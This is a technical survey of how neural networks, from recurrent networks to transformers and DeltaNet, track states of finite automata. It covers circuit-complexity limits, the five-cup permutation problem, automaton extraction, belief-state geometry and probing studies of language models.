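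Several recent designs return to linear recurrence because it allows computation over a whole sequence in parallel during training. In DeltaNet, one of these designs, each token multiplies the state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length one computed from the token, and β is the strength of the change. Take a state with two entries and k = [1, −1]/√2:

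```
β = 1:  [½ ½]        β = 2:  [0 1]
        [½ ½]                [1 0]
```

Setting β = 1 makes the two entries equal, while β = 2 swaps them. If [1, 0] stands for "even" and [0, 1] for "odd", this swap is the update the parity machine makes when it reads a 1. The original DeltaNet kept β between 0 and 1. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2025 that raising the limit to 2, which allows the matrix to have a negative eigenvalue, lets the network track parity and the order of shuffled objects.

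### Parity as a count

A recurrent network has a memory of fixed size and updates it once for every symbol. A transformer's memory grows with the text, but its number of layers stays fixed, so theorists usually compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output. In each class below, the number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the length of the input.

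| Class | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | "and", "or" and "not", with any number of inputs | fixed |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus "are more than half of the inputs 1?" | fixed |
| NC¹ | "and", "or" and "not", with at most two inputs | grows with the logarithm of the length |

Each class includes the one above it. As *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) recounts, early proofs placed transformers in AC⁰ by assuming that attention always selects a single token. Such transformers cannot compute parity, because no AC⁰ circuit can. If attention can average over many tokens, the bound rises to TC⁰, whose circuits can easily compute parity.

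Averaging makes parity easy to compute because parity is the number of 1s modulo 2, or the remainder after dividing by 2. For 1101, attention spread evenly over the four tokens gives the share of 1s, ¾. Multiplying this by the length gives 3, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the parity is odd. If the network's position vectors mark odd and even places, it can find the remainder by, for example, attending to the third position.

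In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Liu, Ash and colleagues proved two general theorems about such shortcuts. The first covers all finite automata and uses the fact that moves can be combined without knowing the starting state. Given eight moves, one layer can combine them into pairs, a second can combine the pairs into fours, and a third can combine the fours. A thousand moves take ten layers, because the depth grows with the logarithm of the length. The second theorem covers automata that decompose into memory cells and counts modulo fixed numbers. For these, the depth does not depend on the length, although the weights may. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a single network that works at every length with the same weights. Eight layers of averaging attention are enough to count modulo any prime.

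A shortcut can produce the automaton's state at every position without using one state to compute the next. On 1101, a counting transformer has totals of 1, 2, 2 and 3 at the four positions, which give "odd", "even", "even" and "odd". A probe on the last layer would find exactly the parity machine's states, in the right order. If a researcher changes the record at the second position from "even" to "odd", the parity machine stays in "odd" on the 0, moves to "even" on the last 1, and rejects the string. The counting transformer still accepts after the same change, because the fourth position takes its total from the input, not from the second position's result.

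The parity machine therefore describes this transformer's behaviour perfectly but gets its procedure wrong. The swap reveals the mistake, but the transformer's answers and a probe of its states would not. This is more troubling for the mapping problem than the two agreement machines that gave the same answers while storing different things, because here even the stored values match.

### Five cups

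In the shell game, someone repeatedly rearranges a row of cups, and the task is to say where each one ends up. With three cups, a network can find the final arrangement in two rounds of counting, even though the order of the moves matters. Every rearrangement of three cups is a rotation by zero, one or two places, possibly followed by a fixed swap, and each swap reverses the direction of all later rotations. The network first counts the swaps before each move modulo 2 and uses the result to mark each rotation plus or minus. It then adds up the marked rotations modulo 3.

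Four cups have 24 arrangements and require four rounds of counting, modulo 2, 3, 2 and 2. The method fails with five cups. A single count modulo 2 can be split off from the 120 arrangements, but the remaining 60 form a block that does not break down further. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a fixed-depth circuit for it would make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. This is why tracking five cups, known as the S₅ word problem, became the standard hard case for transformers, although a finite automaton with 120 states solves it.

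The proof that transformers can't track five cups assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this assumption as widely believed but unproven, and *Applicative theories can count* (2026) still listed the question as open in November 2026. That could change quickly. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes how AI systems proved several long-sought lower bounds that same month, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, the proof would fail, but this would not yet show that a transformer can track five cups.

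A model can get around the limit on depth by using chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate text before it answers. Given 1101, it can write "odd, even, even, odd", working out each word from the previous one and the next symbol. Each step needs only a few layers, and the same method works for 120 arrangements. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers can recognise every regular language this way if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. Very short chains add much less. A proof in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) relies on a lemma that a chain of limited length leaves the model within TC⁰.

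### Four levels of state tracking

The November 2026 hierarchy adds levels below the five-cups case. It sorts automata by the basic parts they need, using a 1965 theorem of Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes that every finite automaton can be broken down into a few kinds of basic part. Its levels correspond to what a program can do with a variable.

| Level | Operation on a variable | Example | Architecture |
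|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | set it once | number of the first noun | softmax transformers with fixed precision: exactly this level |
| aperiodic | overwrite it with a new value | number of the latest noun | Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1: all of this level and part of the next |
| soluble | add to it, modulo a fixed number | parity | transformers with averaging attention: exactly this level, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
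| general finite | swap it with another | five cups | Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2: everything |

Softmax attention is the ordinary form of attention, and it gives every token some weight. Fixed precision means that the number of bits per value doesn't grow with the input. In the result for averaging attention, it can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Gated DeltaNet is DeltaNet with a gate that lets old information fade.

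Some of these placements depend on how the arithmetic is done. Grazzi and colleagues had proved that Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1 cannot compute parity if multiplication is exact, but the 2026 paper constructs a version that can, by exploiting how its numbers are rounded. The placement of fixed-precision transformers likewise depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Any claim that an architecture can or can't carry out some machine is relative to such details.

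### What language asks for

The machine for "the keys to the cabinet are" belongs to the lowest level, because the first noun fixes its state permanently. Clauses nested to a fixed depth need a more complex machine, but one still within the aperiodic level. Softmax transformers can carry out such machines if attention adds up values with extra precision. Linguists know of no rule that makes a sentence acceptable because it has an odd number of words, so the soluble level seems to matter little for grammar.

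Grammar does require nesting without a fixed limit, which puts it outside the hierarchy altogether. Counters don't help much. Twenty nested subjects give about a million combinations of singular and plural. They take about 60 words ("the key that the man that ..."), and over that length two counters that move by at most one per word have at most 121 × 121, or 14,641, combinations of values. Adding more counters only means that they fail at a deeper level of nesting. A transformer has enough memory. But every regular language is also context-free, so if a transformer can't do the five-cup task, there are some context-free languages it can't handle either, though this doesn't show that any human language is one of them.

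Understanding a text can take more than judging its grammar. If five people in a story keep swapping seats at a table, a reader has to solve the five-cup problem to know who ends up by the window. Understanding code can require similar tracking. The hierarchy paper measured how many steps there are in a program where changing a variable would affect the final output. This number is typically high for parity and five cups and low for the two easier levels. In a standard collection of small Python programs, its distribution peaked at both extremes.

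### What training finds

Proofs about architectures concern the best possible weights, but training may find worse ones, or ones that the idealisation excludes. Merrill trained small recurrent networks on strings of the form aⁿbⁿc, with n up to 1,000, and tested them with n between 2,000 and 2,200. In theory, only the LSTM should be able to count that far, but a simple recurrent network with two hidden units scored 100 per cent and a gated recurrent unit scored 99.9. These two networks had stored the count in small differences between values, which saturation would erase. When Merrill added a little random noise to the activations, their scores fell to about 50 per cent, while the LSTM stayed at 99.9. The finite-state description therefore fits these two networks only when noise is added, although their architectures are unchanged.

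Trained models can also fall short of what the proofs allow. The hierarchy paper trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 variable assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the two easiest levels at the lengths they had trained on, but did not generalise reliably to longer sequences even at the lowest level, where a solution for all lengths exists. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can in principle handle every level. It generalised perfectly on the first three, but on general finite problems it generalised only to roughly ten times the training length. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well on the two easier levels but dropped to chance on the two harder ones as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

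The theory is most useful for studying a mechanism when it predicts what to look for. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turned the five-cup problem into Python sessions that swap variables and occasionally print some of them. A transformer with 280 million parameters failed to learn the task, but a DeltaNet of the same size with β up to 2 learned it and could handle longer sessions. In theory, at least one of DeltaNet's heads (units that each keep their own state) must set β close to 2 to swap values. Siems and colleagues found one head, in layer 12, that did so consistently. When they gradually restricted its β to the range from 0 to 1, the model lost track of the variables, but the same restriction on any other head in that layer made no difference. This intervention identified the head that the network relied on, which the proof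 alone does not specify.

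## Recovering state machines from small trained networks

If researchers train a network on a language with a known automaton, they can look for that automaton inside the network and see exactly where the match fails. Most early experiments used recurrent networks, which, like automata, carry one state forward from symbol to symbol.

### Clusters, queries and counterexamples

In 1988 David Servan-Schreiber, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland trained a recurrent network on strings from a small finite-state grammar. They clustered its hidden states by similarity and compared the clusters with the grammar's states. According to Llarena's review of this history, several research teams were extracting whole state machines by the early 1990s. A common method was to treat each cluster of hidden states as one state and note which cluster the network moved to after each symbol. The extracted machine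 depends on how finely one divides the hidden states, and John Kolen and Jordan Pollack objected that the observer's choices can create the machine.

In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav avoided having to fix the number of clusters in advance by using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Their teacher was a trained recurrent network.

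Suppose the network accepts a string if the number of 1s leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by three, so that it accepts 1 and 1111 but not 11 or 111. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Run the network on the shortest strings. It rejects the empty string and 0 but accepts 1, so the machine needs at least two states.
2. Add one more symbol. The network accepts 10 and rejects 11. So far, 10 behaves like 1 and 11 behaves like the empty string, so the algorithm proposes a machine with two states. (It is the parity machine.)
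3. Search for a string on which the proposed machine and the network disagree. One is 111, which the machine accepts and the network rejects.
4. Use this counterexample to find the mistake. The machine is in the same state after the empty string and after 11. But adding a 1 to each gives 1, which the network accepts, and 111, which it rejects. They need separate states.
5. Build a new machine, which now has three states, one for each remainder. Return to step 3, and stop when the search finds no more disagreements.

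Step 3 is the difficult one, because a network can classify strings but can't check an automaton, and there are infinitely many strings to try. Weiss and her colleagues therefore built a second, rough automaton by dividing the space of hidden states into regions and treating each region as a state. When the rough automaton and the proposed one classify a string differently, the method checks how the network classifies it. If the network's answer matches the rough automaton's, the string is a counterexample to the proposed one. If it matches the proposed automaton's, the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them.

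The regions only help to find counterexamples. The extracted machine depends on which strings the network accepts, so a recurrent network that switches between two states would yield the same parity machine as a transformer that counts all the 1s at once. Extraction is therefore a good way to find out which language a network has learned, but it doesn't show that the machine's states correspond to anything in the hidden states.

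### Networks that merge states

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, tested that correspondence directly. They generated about 500 random regular languages and trained a recurrent network to recognise each one, using 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. Many automata can accept the same language, so they compared each network with the minimal automaton, the unique one with the fewest states. The largest of these minimal automata had 14 states.

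They ran each network and its automaton on the same strings and recorded the hidden state and the automaton's state after every symbol. They then trained a decoder, in effect a probe, to predict the automaton's state from the hidden state. Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but neither did very well, and accuracy fell as the automata grew.

Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks were treating some states of the minimal automaton as one. They tried merging every pair of states, kept the merger that raised decoding accuracy most, and repeated the process until only two states were left. Merging always makes decoding easier, and accuracy would be 100 per cent with a single state, so they compared their mergers with random ones. Theirs needed clearly fewer mergers to reach 90 per cent accuracy. They also checked whether the decoded states followed the automaton's transitions.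 They decoded the current hidden state, let the automaton read the next symbol, and compared the result with the state decoded from the network's next hidden state. After a few mergers, the two usually matched.

Many of the mergers made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the procedure first merged two states that both meant "reading a run of letters", although they belonged to different parts of the address. In a language of dates, it tended to merge states that stood for the same position in the string.

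A smaller address language shows what such a merger loses. In this language, an address consists of letters, an @, more letters and a full stop, as in "ab@cd." The minimal automaton has the five states below and a sixth, "reject", which it never leaves. Only "end" is accepting.

| Current state | a letter | @ | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | name | reject | reject |
| name | name | after @ | reject |
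| after @ | domain | reject | reject |
| domain | domain | reject | end |
| end | reject | reject | reject |

In both the "name" and "domain" states, reading a letter leaves the state unchanged. If a network merges them into one state that allows both an @ and a full stop, it still accepts every correct address, but it also accepts the invalid "ab." and "ab@cd@ab." strings. Michalenko and colleagues note that, in general, a merged machine accepts a superset of the original language.

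In a minimal automaton, for any two states, at least one continuation leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other. A network that really has the same hidden states for both must therefore get some strings wrong. Michalenko and colleagues, however, made their rejected strings by swapping or shuffling the characters of accepted ones. In the small address language, every string made this way has exactly one @ and one full stop, and the merged machine classifies all of these correctly. It fails only on strings such as "ab.", which shuffling can't produce, so a network could merge the two states and never make a mistake in training or testing.

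Alternatively, the network may keep the states apart in a way the decoder can't detect. But Michalenko and colleagues gave a nonlinear decoder more capacity than it should have needed, and it still never fitted all of its training examples. Checking whether the network accepts "ab." could settle the question without a decoder. So could replacing its hidden state after "ab@cd" with the one after "ab" and checking whether it still accepts a full stop.

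So the networks matched a machine somewhat coarser than the one that defines the language. This is still a substantial finding, because merging states at random didn't produce as good a fit. But the researchers chose the accuracy threshold at which merging stopped, and a stricter threshold would have produced a coarser machine.

### Parity as a vector and two matrices

Llarena, an independent researcher, presents *Automata in Space* as an alternative to extraction. The manuscript starts from a weighted automaton and compares its state vectors with the hidden states of networks. For parity, the weighted automaton has a start vector and one matrix for each symbol:

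```
start: [0 1]     reading 0: [1 0]     reading 1: [0 1]
                            [0 1]                [1 0]
```

Here [0, 1] stands for "even" and [1, 0] for "odd". The matrix for 0 is the identity, which changes nothing, and the matrix for 1 swaps the two entries. On the string 1101 the automaton goes through these states:

| Symbol read | State vector | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | [0, 1] | even |
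| 1 | [1, 0] | odd |
| 1 | [0, 1] | even |
| 0 | [0, 1] | even |
| 1 | [1, 0] | odd |

The automaton takes the dot product of its last state and a final vector, [1, 0]. The result is 1, so the automaton accepts.

Llarena learned such automata from labelled strings with spectral learning. This method uses a table with a row for each possible beginning of a string and a column for each possible ending. Each cell records whether the two together form a string in the language. For parity, all beginnings with an even number of 1s have identical rows, and all those with an odd number have rows identical to each other. The table therefore has only two distinct rows, so two numbers are enough to represent the state.

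Llarena also trained a weighted automaton by gradient descent, the method used for neural networks. For parity, the matrix for 1 came out as

```
[ 1.011   0.061]
[−0.355  −1.011]
```

This matrix does not look like a swap, but multiplying it by itself gives the identity, apart from rounding, as two swaps would. The state alternates between [0.670, −0.376] for "even" and [0.811, 0.421] for "odd", and the learned final vector turns these into 0 and 1. The mapping problem has an exact solution here, because multiplication alone is enough to show that the matrix switches between two states. However, a weighted automaton lacks the nonlinear functions that make ordinary networks hard to interpret.

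### Six architectures on three small languages

Llarena then compared six architectures on three languages: parity, strings with at least one 1, and strings with no 0s. The architectures were simple recurrent networks, GRUs (gated recurrent units), LSTMs, multilayer perceptrons (plain networks without recurrence or attention), convolutional networks and transformers. The networks trained on all strings of up to 12 symbols and made no errors on 100 test strings of 19 to 24 symbols. Only the recurrent networks learned parity. Llarena used published hand-built parity solutions for the perceptron and the transformer, and did not test convolutional networks on parity.

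In the recurrent networks, the hidden states after successive symbols directly traced the automaton's diagram. The networks often had more distinct hidden states than the automaton had states, but each hidden state lay in the region that leads to the correct answer. Llarena counts all points in one such region as the same state.

That way of counting makes a match almost automatic for these three languages, because each minimal automaton has just two states, one accepting and one rejecting. In a recurrent network, the hidden state after the first three symbols of a longer string is the same as if the string had ended there. So if the network classifies all strings correctly, its hidden state must be in the right region after every symbol, however the network works internally. The remainder-of-three language from the L* example would be a harder test, because two of its three states reject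 and so give the same output. Llarena notes that automata theory has a stricter standard, under which two states are equivalent only if they lead to the same answers after every continuation, and plans to apply it in later work.

The other three architectures have no running state to compare. The perceptron for "at least one 1" turns each symbol into a vector, adds the vectors and classifies the total. Llarena "unrolls" this sum into running totals. If each 1 contributes one and each 0 contributes nothing, the running totals for 0101 are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The network's last step classifies these as reject, accept, accept and accept, which matches the automaton's answer after each symbol. Llarena also unrolls the maximum over positions in convolutional networks and the weighted sum in transformers' attention. A dummy symbol added at the beginning supplies the starting state.

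The left-to-right order in the unrolling, and with it the sequence of states, comes from the researcher. The parity perceptron adds up its inputs, and a sum is the same in any order, so the network gives no reason to prefer one order to another. Adding up the input 1101 from the left gives totals of 1, 2, 2 and 3, or "odd, even, even, odd", as in the counting transformer described earlier. Adding from the right gives 1, 1, 2 and 3, or "odd, odd, even, odd", which are the states the parity machine would go through if it read the string backwards.

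For the transformers trained on the other two languages, Llarena had to use the running totals and also multiply the word vectors by 100 and the output of attention by −0.1 before the outputs traced the automaton's diagram. Llarena found these two values by trial and error. A procedure with two adjustable numbers provides less evidence than one with none, although the hand-built parity transformer didn't need this adjustment.

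The perceptron's running total after two symbols is the total it would compute for a string of just those two symbols, so the unrolled sequence correctly records how the network would classify each beginning of the string. But any accurate classifier would produce the same record. The unrolling does show that these networks count and then divide the possible counts into accepted and rejected ones, which is also how Llarena describes their algorithm. A count is a good intermediate description, but it is not the two-state automaton.

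Llarena still interprets the experiments as evidence that automata are the missing level, and compares mapping brains directly onto grammar with mapping physics onto biology without chemistry. The recurrent networks fit this view best.

### Beliefs over hidden states

The automata so far always have access to their own state, but a reader has to guess what state the writer of a text is in. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, by Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), examines whether a network that predicts the next token keeps track of such guesses.

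One of their examples is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random, where the third symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has three states: S₀ when the next symbol is the 0, S₁ when it is the 1, and Sᵣ when it is the random one. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. The observer's belief about the current state is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1, and each symbol changes it.

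Suppose the observer starts with no information, so the belief is [⅓, ⅓, ⅓] for S₀, S₁ and Sᵣ, and then sees a 1. The process can't have been in S₀, which always produces a 0. The probability that it was in S₁ and produced a 1 is ⅓, because S₁ always produces a 1, and it would now be in Sᵣ. The probability that it was in Sᵣ and produced a 1 is ⅓ × ½ = ⅙, because Sᵣ produces a 1 half the time, and it would now be in S₀. Listed by current state, these probabilities are [⅙, 0, ⅓]. They add up to ½, the probability of seeing a 1, and dividing by ½ gives the new belief, [⅓, 0, ⅔]. After a second 1 the belief becomes [1, 0, 0], because two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by the random symbol.

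In general, if b is the belief and Tₓ is the matrix for symbol x, whose entries give the probability of producing x and moving from one state to another, the new belief is

b′ = b Tₓ / (sum of the entries of b Tₓ)

Apart from the division, this is the update of a weighted automaton. Beliefs are a natural candidate for an intermediate level because they have states and transitions and are already vectors.

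Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of a different three-state process, called Mess3, in which the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal inside a triangle. They then used linear regression to predict the exact belief from the network's 64-dimensional main vector, and the predictions formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

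In Mess3, though, different beliefs always imply different predictions for the next token, so a network has to distinguish them just to predict that token well. A second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that depends on them, provides a better test. Many of its 36 beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but differ about later ones. The network still distinguished them. Distances between its representations closely followed the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), and followed those between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The whole arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues put the vectors from all layers together.

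In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found belief geometry in recurrent networks and LSTMs as well as transformers. Some of these networks needed fewer dimensions than an ordinary hidden-state model of the same data.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a network stores a flat list of states or several independent choices, a question raised earlier by the example of ten pending subjects. They found that networks tended to store independent choices. They ran five processes side by side, each with a three-dimensional state, and combined the five outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. A belief over all combinations varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After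 training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the transformer's activations. When the researchers added noise that linked the processes, so that separate beliefs no longer predicted perfectly, networks still went through a stage with about ten dimensions before using more.

### How a transformer arrives at a belief

The belief update proceeds one token at a time, but a transformer processes all tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 computes the belief without updating it token by token. Attention starts from the belief one would hold without any evidence and adds a separate correction for each token seen so far. Each correction depends only on the token's identity and how far back it occurred. The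 MLP, the next part of the layer, then bends the resulting points into the correct fractal.

The corrections shrink with distance by a factor of 1 − 3x per token, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so a token three places back has about 17 per cent of its original weight. If x is greater than ⅓, the factor is negative and the corrections should alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so Piotrowski and colleagues predicted that one attention head would fail and two would succeed, one adding and one subtracting, and this is what happened in the trained networks.

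As with the shortcuts to automata, the network represents the correct belief at each token but does not compute it by applying the update rule to the previous belief.

A description without belief updating may fit a network equally well. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a three-state process and found that it attended mainly to the most recent tokens. Its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor that sees only the last eight symbols, which does not update a belief. But when old evidence fades quickly, the last few symbols almost entirely determine an exact belief too. In the example with x = 0.15, a token eight places back keeps less than 1 per cent of its weight. Distinguishing the two descriptions requires a process in which distant tokens still matter.

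### Decoded beliefs and used beliefs

Shai and colleagues stated in 2024 that they had not tested whether the network uses the beliefs they decoded. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Because the process is known, they could calculate the correct next-token probabilities for any belief. They shifted the activations towards a chosen belief and compared the network's output with these probabilities.

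| How they found the directions | Error in decoded belief | Error in output after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Plain regression decoded the beliefs best, but shifting activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output, because regression can give large weights to directions along which the activations hardly vary. The weight on each main direction of variation is the direction's covariance with the belief divided by its variance. For example, a direction with a variance of 10 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.05, while one with a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00001 gets a weight of 10. Adding a penalty of 0.01 to both variances leaves the first weight almost unchanged and cuts the second to 0.001. In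 the real network, a single direction with practically no variance accounted for more than 90 per cent of the plain probe's squared weight.

So the network does use its beliefs, but not along the directions that decode them best. The penalised probe also had an advantage that the table doesn't show, because Emneby and colleagues chose the size of its penalty by how well the shifts worked. They changed the activations after the last layer, where a change can affect the next prediction but not any later belief. Their result therefore shows that the output depends on the belief, but not whether one belief feeds into the next. Piotrowski and colleagues' account suggests that it does not.

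Untrained networks are another necessary comparison. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on a four-state process, then decoded beliefs about the state from them and from otherwise identical transformers with random weights. When the symbols gave clear evidence about the state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between decoded and exact beliefs (0 for identical distributions) was 0.029 with training and 0.032 without. When the evidence was less clear, the divergence was 0.025 for both, and a probe given only the last four tokens did better, at 0.011. In this setting, being able to decode a belief is not evidence that training created it.

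Swapping activations gave a clearer result. X sorted the trained networks' activations into four clusters and replaced one activation with another from the same cluster or a different one. When the symbols gave clear evidence about the state, a replacement from a different cluster changed the prediction by 0.227 more than one from the same cluster. The difference dropped to 0.072 when the evidence was weaker and 0.002 when the symbols gave little evidence. Four discrete states therefore describe some of these networks but not others, although all of them predicted almost as well as possible.

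### From known machines to grammar

These checks depend on knowing the right answer. Emneby and colleagues could tell that a shift had failed because Mess3 determines the correct output for every belief, and Michalenko and colleagues could tell that states had merged because they knew how many states there should be. Nobody has a minimal automaton for English or a formula for the correct next word.

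In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to move closer to real language while keeping a known answer. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while one of eight hidden settings influenced its word choices, and the setting changed by moving between neighbours on a ring. A separate transformer, trained only on the text, came to represent how likely each setting was at a given point (R² = 0.49). But a control network trained on text in which the setting could jump to any other reached 0.41 on the same text. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the settings, and at most a small part from representing how they follow one another. The arrangement of the settings within the network is better evidence that it learned the ring. Of all 2,520 ways to order eight points on a ring, the true order fitted the main network's averages best, but it did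 not stand out in the controls.

In Gemma-2-9B, an existing large model, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies 13 groups of features whose shape is consistent with representing beliefs. The paper calls this evidence preliminary because features can form such a shape without representing beliefs.

Success on tiny regular languages is weak evidence of success on grammar. Counting is enough for Llarena's three languages because the order of the symbols makes no difference, but order matters a great deal in grammar. A network that only counted singular and plural nouns could not tell "the key to the cabinets" from "the keys to the cabinet", and would get one of the verbs wrong. Michalenko and colleagues' languages do depend on order, but their automata have at most 14 states, and tracking whether each of ten pending subjects is singular or plural requires 1,024.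 With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrices of a weighted automaton that size would contain about 52 billion numbers. Llarena lists this growth among the method's main limits.

Nesting is harder still. Shai and colleagues point out that matching brackets, normally described with a stack, can also be described as a hidden-state process, but only one with infinitely many states. A network could hold beliefs over those states only in compressed form, and the experiments on three to five states don't show what that form would be.

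## Whether large language models track states step by step

Researchers have no automaton for English, but they can give a language model a task with a known automaton, such as tracking shuffled cups, and check whether the model goes through the automaton's states. Most of the studies below use models trained or fine-tuned on the task, so they show what transformers tend to learn from that training. A chatbot may do something different when it reads a story.

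### Shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, fine-tuned a small pretrained model, Pythia-160M, to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one. They also trained GPT-2 models and other sizes of Pythia, some of them from scratch. They first worked out how several procedures would look from layer to layer:

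| Procedure | Where a probe should find the current order |
|---|---|
| Apply one rearrangement per layer | at one more position with each layer |
| Combine neighbouring rearrangements, then pairs, then fours | at twice as many positions with each layer |
| Count everything in parallel (possible for three objects) | at all positions after a fixed number of layers |

Probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected under the second procedure. Li and colleagues also intervened on the model by changing the first rearrangement and then, at one layer, restoring the original activations for the beginning of the sequence. The stretch they had to restore to get the original answer back grew exponentially with the layer's depth, which also fits the second procedure. They found no sign of the other two procedures.

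The second procedure resembles the one behind Liu, Ash and colleagues' theorem about all finite automata. Most of its intermediate vectors record the combined effect of a stretch of moves, not a state. A vector gives the order of the objects only when its stretch goes back to the start.

Some models also used a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a rearrangement amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. Knowing the parity of the total rules out half of the possible orders. These models computed the parity in early layers, where some attention heads attended mainly to the odd rearrangements, and worked out the rest of the order by combining neighbouring rearrangements. On sequences longer than those in training, they still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the order wrong. Models without the shortcut generally did better on long sequences.

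Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which procedure a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models usually didn't use the shortcut, but they adopted it when trained on parity first. An automaton with 120 states gives the right answers for five objects, but it doesn't describe how either kind of model computes them. Li and colleagues caution that a model using a given procedure must show the patterns they found, but that showing those patterns doesn't prove it uses the procedure. The evidence is still enough to rule out a procedure that takes one step per layer.

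### Boxes whose contents change

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied pretrained models without further training. Each story lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and breaks off after words like "Box 1 contains the". A model that updated its record at every sentence would by then represent the contents of all seven boxes, not only the one being asked about.

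Researchers gave CodeLlama-13B stories about objects in boxes and trained linear probes on its vector for the last word. For objects that the story had mentioned, probes predicting which box each object was in were right less than 30 per cent of the time (chance is about 12). Probes predicting only whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time (chance is about 50). So the model seems to gather the relevant information about a box once that box has been specified. It also didn't work through that box's history layer by layer, since the box's earlier contents were no easier to decode from earlier layers.

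Probes can miss information, but the model's handling of "remove" supports the same conclusion. The model marks the object's token, and this mark makes the model less likely to name the object later, whichever box the sentence mentioned. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark, the removed object reappeared in the answer. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number did not have this effect.

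In the standard stories each object occurs only once, so crossing it off everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote stories in which it doesn't, and counted how often the object wrongly vanished:

| Story | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A hat is in Box 3, and someone removes a hat from Box 0, which has none | 84 | 49 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56 | 27 |
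| Someone removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62 | 1 |

Erasing the mark at the best layer fixed 59 to 74 per cent of the failures in the first two rows. It helped less in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The larger model almost never makes that third mistake, so it must have some additional way of handling order. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better on all three.

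Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from Li's because the answer to their task is already in the text. A model can look up "peach", but the current order of the objects doesn't appear anywhere in a list of rearrangements. The position of the question may matter too, because a model that reads from left to right can't know which box to follow until it reaches the question. Stories that named the box at the start would be a fairer test of whether the model can update a record as it reads.

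### States written into the text

With chain of thought, a model can store the state in its own text. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers to write down the state after every step on three tasks with 60 states each. The hardest task used rearrangements of five objects. The next state depends only on the state just written and the next input symbol. There are 3,600 possible combinations of the two, and 60 of them lead to each state.

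Zhang and colleagues swapped activations between runs and found that the MLPs in the last layers contributed most to tracking the state. They then recorded which combinations activated each neuron. In the last layer they could assign 90 per cent of the neurons to a particular state, and about 15 per cent responded to exactly the 60 combinations that lead to that state. Inputs activated almost the same neurons when they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones when they led to different states. They conclude that the model contains an implicit finite automaton.

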